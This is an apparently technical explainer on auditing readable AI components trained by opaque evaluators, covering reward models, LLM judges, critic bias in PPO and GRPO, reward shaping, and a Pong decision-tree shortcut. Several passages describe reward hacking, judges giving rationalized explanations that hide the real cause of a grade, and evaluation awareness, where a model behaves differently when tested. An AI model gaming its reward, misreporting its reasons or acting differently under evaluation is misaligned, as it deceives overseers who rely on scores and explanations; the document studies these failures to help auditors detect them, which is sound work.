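# Auditing Readable AI Components Trained by Opaque Evaluators

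## How readable components are trained by evaluators nobody can read

Many AI systems have a *readable component*, which is a trained part, or the output of one, that a person can inspect directly. Examples include a decision tree that steers a machine, a summary of a long document, an answer to a question, and the transcript of a debate between two models. Engineers usually train these components rather than write them by hand, and a second model scores their output during training. This second model is usually an *opaque evaluator*, meaning that anyone with access can get a score from it, but nobody can reliably inspect how it arrived at that score. Training can turn the evaluator's mistakes into consistent patterns in the readable component, and a person reading the component may not recognize those patterns as mistakes.

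Suppose a shop wants a model that answers customers in two or three sentences. One customer asks whether a lamp can be returned after forty days. The model writes several answers, and a second language model, the judge, grades each one 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A training algorithm then adjusts the first model so that answers like the accepted ones become more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. This process repeats with new questions many thousands of times. The shop's returns rules affect training only through the judge's grades. If the judge applies the wrong rules, or rewards a confident tone over a correct date, the algorithm has no other information it could use to correct the error.

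### The parts of a training pipeline

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from scores, the shop's answering model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. The *reward* is the score, a single number that the evaluator gives and the training algorithm uses. The best-known version of this arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts RLHF among the important tools for deploying current systems. In the loop Lambert describes, the policy answers a set of prompts, an evaluator scores the answers, and the algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy slightly. This often repeats over thousands or millions of batches.

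The size and direction of each step depend on the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than expected. Under the policy gradient formula, an answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In actor-critic methods, the expectation comes from a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. The critic is used alongside the policy during training, but the finished system does not need it. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, the critic for a language model is itself a large language model. At every token (a word or a piece of one), it predicts how much reward is still to come.

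A *reward model* produces the score that a critic predicts. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a network learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an answer's score and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Engineers train the reward model before reinforcement learning begins and then use it to score finished answers.

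An *LLM judge* can also supply the reward. Engineers give an existing large language model grading instructions and use its grade as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate screens and menus, assigns this role to judges where a task is too ambiguous for fixed rules. Some developers also use judges instead of people to make the comparisons from which a reward model learns. In that case, an auditor who asks only which model supplied the reward would miss the judge.

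*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) carries out the update step without a critic. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average, usually dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This removes one opaque evaluator but keeps the one that issues the reward. It also makes credit assignment coarser. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that a group average cannot assign credit within an episode. In a language model, every token of an answer normally gets the same advantage, so a false sentence in an otherwise good answer is reinforced as much as the sentences around it.

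Many pipelines add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the resulting objective as reward minus a penalty for drift. The penalty limits how hard training optimizes the reward, including any errors in it. But it depends only on distance, so it penalizes a move towards better answers as much as an equally large move towards worse ones. Lambert notes that many codebases for training reasoning models turn the penalty off entirely.

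The loop can produce *reward hacking*, in which the score rises although the policy is not doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, only that an error in the evaluator gives some answers high scores and that the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

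### What "opaque" means

An evaluator can be opaque even to a company that owns all its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, because the company may still be unable to tell from them why one answer scored 1 and another 0. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The methods it surveys for studying networks' internal workings can recover parts of a computation, but they need access to the network's internal activity, which someone who rents an evaluator over the internet often does not have.

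An LLM judge can write out its reasons, but that doesn't necessarily make it readable, because the explanation may not have led to the verdict. One influential prompt, reprinted in the RLHF Book, tells the judge to compare two answers and give a short explanation before stating a verdict. That order suggests that the verdict follows from the explanation, even when it doesn't. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the judge's decision. A rationalized explanation persuades human readers but cites features that did not cause the decision.

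An auditor cannot tell from reading a judge's explanation whether it reports what caused the grade. The auditor has to change something that should not matter, such as a label attributing the answer to an expert, leave the answer's text alone, and see whether the grade changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari et al., 2026) pairs this test with a count of how often the judge's written reasons mention the label. If the grade changes with the label but the reasons mention only clarity and depth, the reasons leave out a cause of the grade. The auditor therefore has to check the explanation like any other model output, and cannot treat it as a record of how the judge reached the grade.

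### Ten answers and four outcomes

Suppose the shop's model writes ten answers about the lamp. Six are correct under the returns rules and four are wrong. The judge also accepts six, including at least one of the wrong answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 (correct acceptances) | 1 (false rejection) | 6 |
| Wrong answers | 1 (false acceptance) | 3 (correct rejections) | 4 |
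| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A *false acceptance* is a bad output that the evaluator rewards, and a *false rejection* is a good output that it doesn't reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, defines the two rates with different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here one in four, or 25%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here one in six, or about 17%.

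The average score in this example is 0.6, the same as the true accuracy, so comparing the two numbers would not reveal that the judge misgraded two of the ten answers. GRPO then encourages the wrong answer that the judge accepted as strongly as the five correct ones, and discourages the correct answer that the judge rejected as strongly as the three wrong ones. The standard deviation of the ten scores is about 0.49, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or roughly +0.82, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.6)/0.49, or roughly −1.22.

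The harm depends largely on whether the errors have a pattern. Gupta and Joshi, following Egashira and colleagues, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. With random errors at the rates above, a correct answer earns 0.83 on average and a wrong one 0.25, so training still favors correct answers.

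Now suppose the wrong answer got through because it cited a section number from the returns rules, and the judge accepts every answer that cites one. The policy can learn to cite section numbers, and how readily it does so depends partly on how often the starting policy already writes such answers (their *propensity*). Their share of each group may grow from round to round until all ten answers cite a section number and score 1.0, whether or not they are right about the lamp. Each score then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and this question gives the algorithm no further reward signal to undo the error.

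False acceptances and false rejections also look different from outside. A false acceptance raises the average score, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A false rejection lowers the average at first, but the average recovers once the policy stops writing the kind of answer that the judge rejects. Customers then no longer see that kind of answer, even though it was good.

### Three ordinary checks

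Such a system usually looks fine when someone reads the component and a sample of its outputs and the team watches the average scores.

Reading a component works best when it is a set of rules. A person can follow a decision tree's branches to find out what it does with any given input. The tree does not show where its branches came from or how often real inputs will reach each one. A rule that brakes a vehicle at twelve metres looks the same whether twelve metres is the right distance or a critic overrated the states just beyond it. A summary or an answer reveals less than a tree because the reader sees only the policy's output. Barez and colleagues observe that two models can behave identically on the same inputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out an important paragraph can read well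 to someone who has not seen the original.

Reading a sample of outputs can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one output in a hundred, a reader who checks fifty random outputs has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. At one in a thousand, the chance is about 95%. Readers may also see a fault without noticing it. Training tends to remove the errors that the evaluator catches, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator learned from human preferences, those errors will probably look right to a hurried human too. Barez and colleagues discuss a further problem, evaluation awareness, in which a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. The sample then represents ordinary use badly.

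There are two kinds of average score. One is the training reward, which is weak evidence because the evaluator under suspicion produces it. Holding back some prompts does not fix this. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones, from over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores improve even on held-out data while the results move further from what people wanted. A held-out set can reveal overfitting, but not over-optimization if the same reward model scores it, so a run can look healthy, with reward still climbing, after the answers have begun to get worse.

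The other sort of average is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with its own marking scheme. A benchmark is independent of the evaluator, but its overall score can still hide a failure on one topic. A model can go from 90% to 92% overall while falling from 90% to 40% on a topic that makes up one question in twenty-five, provided it reaches about 94% on everything else. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top score and as test questions leak into training data. If the developer trains the model further, the old score no longer describes the model in use.

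The evaluator's scores supply only the bottom row of the ten-answer table, six accepted and four rejected. The two rows above it require a *gold check*, a trusted measure of correctness that stays out of training. For the shop, this could be an employee who looks up the returns rules for each answer. Gold checks usually cost far more per answer than the evaluator does, which is why the shop trained against a judge instead. An auditor can afford only a limited number, so choosing which answers to check requires some prior idea of where the errors are likely to be. The remaining questions are which evaluator errors the three ordinary checks miss and what would find them.

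## When a critic's errors reach the policy and when they cancel

If a critic's error is the same for every action available in a given situation, it leaves the policy's average update unchanged, even when the error is fifty times the difference in value between two actions. A much smaller error can reverse the update if it varies from one action to another.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

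Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Let Q(s,a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's own choices. Training tries to raise V at the start of an episode (one complete run, such as one answer), so the algorithm needs the gradient of V, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters. By the product rule,

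∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The last term contains the same gradient one step later. Substituting the formula into itself until the episode ends leaves only terms of the first kind, one for every state the policy visits. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, their sum is an average over actions the policy actually takes:

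∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Q(s_t,a_t) ]

where J is V at the start. This is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any policy with differentiable probabilities. The formula has no term for how a change in the policy shifts the mix of states it meets, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient from sampled episodes alone.

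Now subtract from Q a *baseline* b(s), any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution in each state is

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Nothing in the proof requires b(s) to be accurate. A critic that estimates V(s) and serves only as a baseline can therefore be wrong by any amount without biasing the expected gradient. What its errors do change, often a great deal, is the noise in each sample.

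In a simple example, a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, with equal probability. A's true value is 1.0 and B's is 0.8. The policy has one adjustable number per action, called a logit, that sets the probabilities. The gradient on A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.05, so training should make A more likely. Each sample contributes +0.5 times the advantage if the policy drew A, and −0.5 times the advantage if it drew B.

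| Critic | Sample when A is drawn | Sample when B is drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact baseline, 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Baseline too high by 10 | −4.95 | +5.05 | 0.05 |
| Exact baseline, but B scored 1.1 instead of 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.025 |

When the baseline is off by 10, individual samples scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 5, so it takes about 10,000 of them to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Their average still points towards A. If the critic instead overrates B by 0.3, the average points towards B, and more samples only reduce the noise around that wrong answer.

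According to Sutton and colleagues, a critic that scores actions has to get their relative values right within each state, but not their absolute level. They also found that even an imperfect critic of this kind adds no bias if its training has converged and its form matches the policy's in a way they call "compatible". Its remaining error is then orthogonal to the policy gradient and doesn't affect it. For a common kind of policy, a compatible critic has to be linear in the same features as the policy, which large critic networks generally are not.

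### Bootstrapping and λ

In practice nobody knows Q. The simplest estimate is the reward that actually followed the action, which is right on average but noisy, because it also reflects everything the policy did afterwards. *Bootstrapping* cuts the noise by replacing some of the later rewards with the critic's own estimate of them. In its shortest form, the advantage estimate is

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

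where r_t is the immediate reward, V̂ is the critic and γ is a discount on later rewards. The critic appears twice. V̂(s_t) is a baseline, and its error cancels. V̂(s_{t+1}) stands in for reward, and its error does not cancel, since the action helps determine which state comes next. If B leads to a state that the critic values at 1.1 when the policy really earns 0.8 from there, the result is the table's −0.025, even though this critic never scores an action directly.

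Most PPO implementations use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a compromise analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015). GAE adds up the one-step terms with shrinking weights, δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains. At λ = 1 the intermediate critic values cancel in pairs and leave the actual discounted rewards minus V̂(s_t).

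To see where bias enters, write e(s) for the critic's error in state s. Collecting terms, the error in the advantage estimate is

−e(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[ e(s_{t+1}) + γλ e(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)² e(s_{t+3}) + … ]

The leading term, −e(s_t), is the harmless baseline error. The rest biases the gradient to the extent that it differs between actions, and it vanishes at λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues consider bias "more pernicious" than variance because it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They also note that a λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 causes it even with a perfect critic if the real goal is undiscounted reward.

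In long episodes, a λ close to 1 protects less against critic errors than it seems to. In the two-action example with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, if the critic overrates only the state that follows B, just 0.015 of the 0.3 error reaches the advantage estimate, and the gradient falls slightly, to 0.046. If the critic overrates n consecutive states after B by the same amount, the share of the error that reaches the estimate is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The update favours B once n reaches 22 tokens, which is about one sentence.

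Some language-model pipelines therefore tie λ to the answer's length H by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where engineers choose α. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) calculate the actual outcome's remaining weight at the first token of a long answer. It is about 0.51 for α = 1.5 but only 0.000045 for α = 0.1, so at α = 0.1 the critic's estimate almost completely replaces the outcome.

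They also measured the resulting bias in simulated control tasks by estimating the true gradient from about two million episodes, then computing its cosine with each method's average gradient. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the average gradient of every PPO variant that bootstrapped was less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, and the variant that relied most on its critic lost more alignment as training went on. The expected cosine for a batch of B episodes is roughly c/√(1 + ν/B), where c is the alignment of the average gradient and ν measures noise. A bigger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Training results followed the same pattern. At large batch sizes, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in six of seven settings, but mostly tied with or trailed lightly bootstrapped PPO. They measured gradients directly only in the control tasks, so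 for language models the evidence for this explanation is that the results follow a similar pattern.

### Potential-based shaping, where an error also cancels

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a policy towards a distant goal. This practice, called reward shaping, can go badly wrong. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a bicycle-riding agent that earns a bonus for balancing on its way to a destination. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy under the new reward may be to ride in circles and collect the bonus.

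Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes which policy is best. It uses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. With γ = 1, the bonuses over an episode are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, which sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If the potential is zero at the end, every policy's total changes by the same −Φ(s₀). The cyclist gains the balancing bonus on getting upright and loses it later, so circling adds nothing to the total. With γ below 1, some moves around a loop can still give a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the discounted total of the bonuses is still the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further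 assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

The potential can be entirely wrong without changing which policy is optimal. It can even change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses this result to justify improving a potential while the policy learns from it. In episodes of finite length, however, the potential must be zero in every final state. If an engineer shapes a language model's reward with a potential that is 0.3 when an answer ends confidently and 0 when it ends with a doubt, the leftover 0.3 is an ordinary reward for confidence. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that if the potential depends on the action, the agent must also add it back when choosing an action, or its choices will differ from those under the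 original reward.

Schulman and colleagues observe that δ_t is exactly the shaped reward with the critic as the potential. At λ = 1, the critic's values cancel along the episode just as potentials do, leaving only the error in the starting state's value, which is a baseline error. A λ below 1 discounts each successive term more steeply, so neighbouring values no longer cancel and the critic's errors become part of what the policy is trained to maximize.

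### What the cancellation depends on

The proof assumes that actions are drawn from the current policy and that the baseline does not depend on the action. Real training code breaks both conditions to some degree. PPO typically makes several updates from each batch of episodes, so after the first update the policy differs from the one that produced the data. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, confirm that state-only critic error cancels when the data come from the current policy, but their bound has separate error terms for reused data, policy drift and clipping. They analyse raw advantages and note that normalizing them, as many implementations do, would require another bias term.

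PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can move an action's probability, can make an otherwise harmless baseline error harmful. PPO stops raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage once it has grown by a set fraction, and stops lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage once it has shrunk by a set fraction. When the baseline is too high by 10, A and B both have negative advantages, so PPO applies the limit for negative advantages to A when it should apply the one for positive advantages. The proof does not cover this effect of the advantage's sign on the update.

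A baseline can also depend on the action by accident. If the critic trains on an episode and then scores that same episode, it may have partly memorized the outcome. *T1* (2026), a training recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, avoids this by giving the actor the values the critic computed before its update. Privileged critics, which see information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution, can have a similar problem. Wei and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding it: once the state is known, the extra information must reveal nothing about the policy's next action. A reference solution written beforehand meets this condition, but the policy's own finished answer does not.

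Several groups reported faster learning with baselines designed to depend on the action, and attributed the improvement to less noise with no added bias. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code behind those reports and traced the gains to bias that subtle implementation choices had introduced.

Even an exact cancellation applies only to a single expected update, so the choice of baseline can still affect the course of learning. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines with identical variance and found that the policy learned differently under each. With low baselines, the policy committed early to whichever actions it happened to sample, and some runs settled on an inferior action. Runs that used the value function as the baseline reached the optimal policy, though sometimes slowly.

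### Why training finds a critic's overestimates

Some actor-critic methods adjust the policy's action in each state to increase the critic's score for that state and action. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for controlling robots, is one example. Such updates turn the critic's random errors into a systematic one, because they tend to move the policy towards actions the critic overrates and away from those it underrates. For example, if ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring action looks about 1.5 better than it is.

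Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that DDPG's critic overestimates the value of the policy's actions under mild assumptions, and explained how the error grows. The critic learns the value of one state partly from its own estimate for the next, so an overrated action raises the estimates of the states leading to it, and the policy then heads for those states too. The researchers trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots and compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the rewards the policy collected in 1,000 episodes from sampled states. The estimates were clearly too high for both robots. In a related experiment, they removed a standard stabilizing device from the critic. Its estimates still converged while the policy stayed fixed, but diverged wildly once the policy was learning from them,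 which suggests that the interaction between the two caused the divergence.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy for overestimation, part of a method called TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the learning target. This can make the estimates too low. They accepted that because the policy avoids underrated actions, so training does not spread underestimates the way it spreads overestimates. The remedy's effect depended on the task. Removing it from the full method lowered average return from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 4,565 to 2,579 on the two-legged Walker2d, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

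The lower-of-two rule from 2018 is now textbook material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it as part of soft actor-critic, another widely used control method, for much the same reason. Underestimates may slow learning, but overestimates can pull the policy towards gains that do not exist. Later work has tried to reduce the rule's pessimism. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) lists three successors that address TD3's underestimation and proposes mixing pessimistic value estimates with more optimistic exploration. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces overestimation to uncertainty in the bootstrapped targets and subtracts an amount that depends on that uncertainty.

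PPO samples actions and reinforces those with high advantages, rather than maximizing its critic's score in this way. At λ = 1, the policy is therefore not rewarded for reaching a state just because the critic overrates it. With bootstrapping, the policy is rewarded for this and can drift towards such states over many updates. If the policy is a decision tree, the resulting branch looks like any other.

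### How accurate critics are in language-model training

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO critics on mathematics problems. They had the language model finish each partial solution 256 times and used the share of correct finishes as the true value. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the critic started with low accuracy and improved until about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of that value. Errors grew towards the end of a solution, which Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute to early steps resembling the training data more closely.

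The critic was even worse at choosing between alternatives. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training. Yet it looked well trained by the usual diagnostic, *explained variance*, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant.

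These results are compatible because most of the variation in success may lie between problems rather than between steps. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and equally common hard ones 10% of the time, while steps typically shift those chances by 10 points. A critic that outputs only each problem's average would explain about 94% of the variance in the true values, but it could not rank the possible next steps within a problem.

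*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern within individual answers and named it value flattening. The true chance of success often jumped or collapsed from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's estimate barely moved, or moved the wrong way. The same critics could tell answers that would succeed from answers that would fail, and they got better at this during training. Part of the cause is that when the only reward comes at the end, every token of an answer has the same training target R. The average squared error then equals (v̄ − R)² plus the variance of the critic's estimates within the answer, where v̄ is their mean. The loss therefore penalizes the critic for changing its estimate partway through. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, which cut its error by 36% at 30% of the way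 through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The policies also improved.

A flat critic's effect on the policy depends on λ. Li and colleagues used λ = 1, where flatness adds no bias and the critic removes less noise than it could. With λ = 0.95, a completely flat critic would make each one-step term zero until the final reward arrives. A token 100 places before the end would receive about 0.6% of the credit or blame that the last token gets, so a false premise in the opening sentence would go almost uncorrected.

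Better estimates help. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh completions from each step, and matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on a small model and two thirds on a larger one. Other work improves the critic instead. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) limits predictions to the possible range of rewards, trains the critic on actual outcomes and adapts λ to answer length. The method matches or beats group-based training on mathematical and rubric-graded tasks, and the paper concludes that critics are not inherently a weakness. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), critics that write text before giving an estimate improve more with model size than critics that output only a number.

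Such differences in quality can depend on one setting. In *T1*'s experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from ten to twenty times that of the policy increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to +0.11. A value of −39 means that the variance of the critic's errors was forty times that of the outcomes it predicted. But *T1*'s recipe uses γ = λ = 1, and with those settings even a critic this poor mostly adds noise.

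### What training without a critic removes

GRPO has no critic through which the errors above could reach the policy. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that critic-free methods often outperform methods with a poorly fitted critic. But working without a critic makes credit assignment coarser and usually makes updates noisier, and the noise matters most in small batches. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with terminal agents, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at smaller batch sizes, and the two tied at the largest.

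The group average includes the score of the answer being judged, so as a baseline it is not strictly independent of the action. This has little effect with plain subtraction, where the expected gradient for a group of G answers is multiplied by (G − 1)/G and keeps its direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that estimates from small groups misstate an answer's true advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) stresses that the average also sets no standard of correctness. In a group of ten bad answers with unequal scores, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

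Errors in the reward itself remain. If a reward model, rather than a critic, scores B at 1.1, the average gradient favours B under GRPO and under PPO at every λ. Removing the critic or setting λ to 1 makes the policy follow the reward more closely, including its errors.

### Questions to ask of a critic

1. **What can the critic see?** If its input includes the action it is scoring, or anything that reveals that action, its errors need not cancel. The auditor should also check whether it trained on an episode before scoring it.
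2. **Does its output replace any reward?** The answer is in the values of λ and γ and the length of typical episodes. With γ = 1, the actual outcome of an episode of H steps has a weight of λ^(H−1) at the first step, and the critic's estimates supply the rest.
3. **What happens at the end of an episode?** Some trainers cut off long episodes and let the critic estimate the missing reward. That estimate can bias the update even at λ = 1.
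4. **Does the policy update climb the critic's score?** If so, the auditor should expect overestimates and repeat the comparison Fujimoto and colleagues made, between predicted values and the rewards the policy really collects.
5. **Can the critic rank alternatives from the same starting point?** Explained variance does not answer this. Restarting the model from a few dozen partial answers and counting successes does, provided that a gold check decides what counts as a success. Otherwise the test measures only how well the critic predicts the reward model or judge.
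6. **Which other steps use the advantage?** Clipping, normalization and repeated use of a batch can all turn a harmless baseline error into a biased update.
7. **Did anyone keep the critic?** The released model runs without it, so developers may have deleted it. Saved copies from several points in training let an auditor test whether its errors grew as the policy learned from them.

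## What reading a policy written as a program or decision tree shows

A decision tree picks an action by applying yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether a pole is leaning left. A short program computes the action from a formula. Either can replace the neural network that usually serves as the policy in a control task, but training the tree or program usually still involves a neural network, which influences the resulting rules.

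### Three ways to train a readable policy

VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copies a trained neural network, called the teacher, into a tree. The teacher plays the task first. Successive trees then play it, and VIPER labels each state they reach with the action the teacher would have taken. Each new tree trains on the labelled states collected so far, which VIPER samples in proportion to

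w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s,a)

where V and Q are the teacher's values. The weight is the teacher's estimate of how much the worst action would cost. If the teacher values a state at 10 and its worst action at 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, and the state turns up a hundred times as often in the training data. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score, while unweighted copying needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

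The teacher's errors can therefore reach the tree through the labels and the weights. If the teacher rates every action in a dangerous state as about equally good, that state gets almost no weight, and the tree may choose badly there even if the teacher chose correctly.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train a tree directly with decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), a variant of PPO. A tree can't be adjusted smoothly, so DTPO fits a new one in each round. The current tree acts for 10,000 steps, a neural critic supplies the advantages, and the algorithm calculates how the action probabilities should shift. It then fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities and keeps it if the training objective improves. As Vos and Verwer point out, the critic "does not affect the interpretability of the policy model", but at DTPO's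 λ of 0.95, its errors can still bias the rules that the tree learns. As a partial safeguard, DTPO regularly tests the tree in the task itself and returns the version that scored best.

Vos and Verwer compared VIPER and DTPO on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves (the endpoints that name an action). The trees tended to succeed or fail along with the corresponding neural method. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, VIPER's teacher averaged 0.19 and its tree 0.27, while DTPO and PPO both averaged 1.00. In a large, slippery maze, VIPER's teacher averaged 0.64 and its tree 0.62, while PPO averaged 0.01 and DTPO 0.15.

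*Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) evolves short programs as policies. At regular intervals, the method takes the best program's actions in a batch of states and adjusts them up to 50 times, each time in the direction that raises the average score from TD3's two critics. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines 50 candidate programs, favouring those whose outputs are closest to the adjusted actions. Updates of this kind tend to lead to actions that the critics overrate, so the programs may learn to choose those actions.

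The test task was a square, one unit on each side, with a reward of 10 for reaching one corner and a penalty of 10 for entering a forbidden area in the middle. Average returns ended up comparable to those of ordinary TD3. Yet two of the four programs that Deproost and colleagues printed tend to steer into the forbidden area. One of them simplifies to

a₀ = −exp(x)
a₁ = −cos((x + 2y)·x·y)

where x and y give the agent's position, and a₀ and a₁ set its horizontal and vertical movement. Actions range from −1 to 1, and an action of 1 moves the agent by 0.1. Since x is never negative, the first line always calls for a full step to the left. From (0.65, 0.55), the program moves the agent to about (0.55, 0.47), inside the forbidden area, which spans 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions. Anyone can do this calculation, but nothing in the two lines refers to the forbidden area or suggests checking that point.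 The results also leave the cause open: the critics may have overrated these moves, or the genetic search may simply not have found a better program.

### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play it through a *concept bottleneck*, a stage that reduces each screen to quantities a person can name, such as object positions and the distances between objects. They used PPO to train a small neural network on these quantities, then used VIPER to copy the network into a decision tree.

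The researchers followed the tree's branches for one game state and found that the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more dependable signal.

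Neither the scores nor *importance maps*, the usual explanation tool, had revealed this. An importance map, also called a saliency map, highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. For ordinary neural agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for a player who watches the ball and aims past the opponent. Such a map shows that an object matters, but not how the network uses it. Maps can sometimes signal a problem, though. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the map for a different strong Pong agent showed that it attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball.

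To confirm their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. They also trained a version of the tree agent whose inputs did not include the opponent.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Tree with all objects as inputs | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Tree without the opponent as an input | 17.5 | Still able to play |

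Random play scores −20.7 in the ordinary game, and the maximum is 21. Removing one input got rid of the shortcut without reducing the tree's performance.

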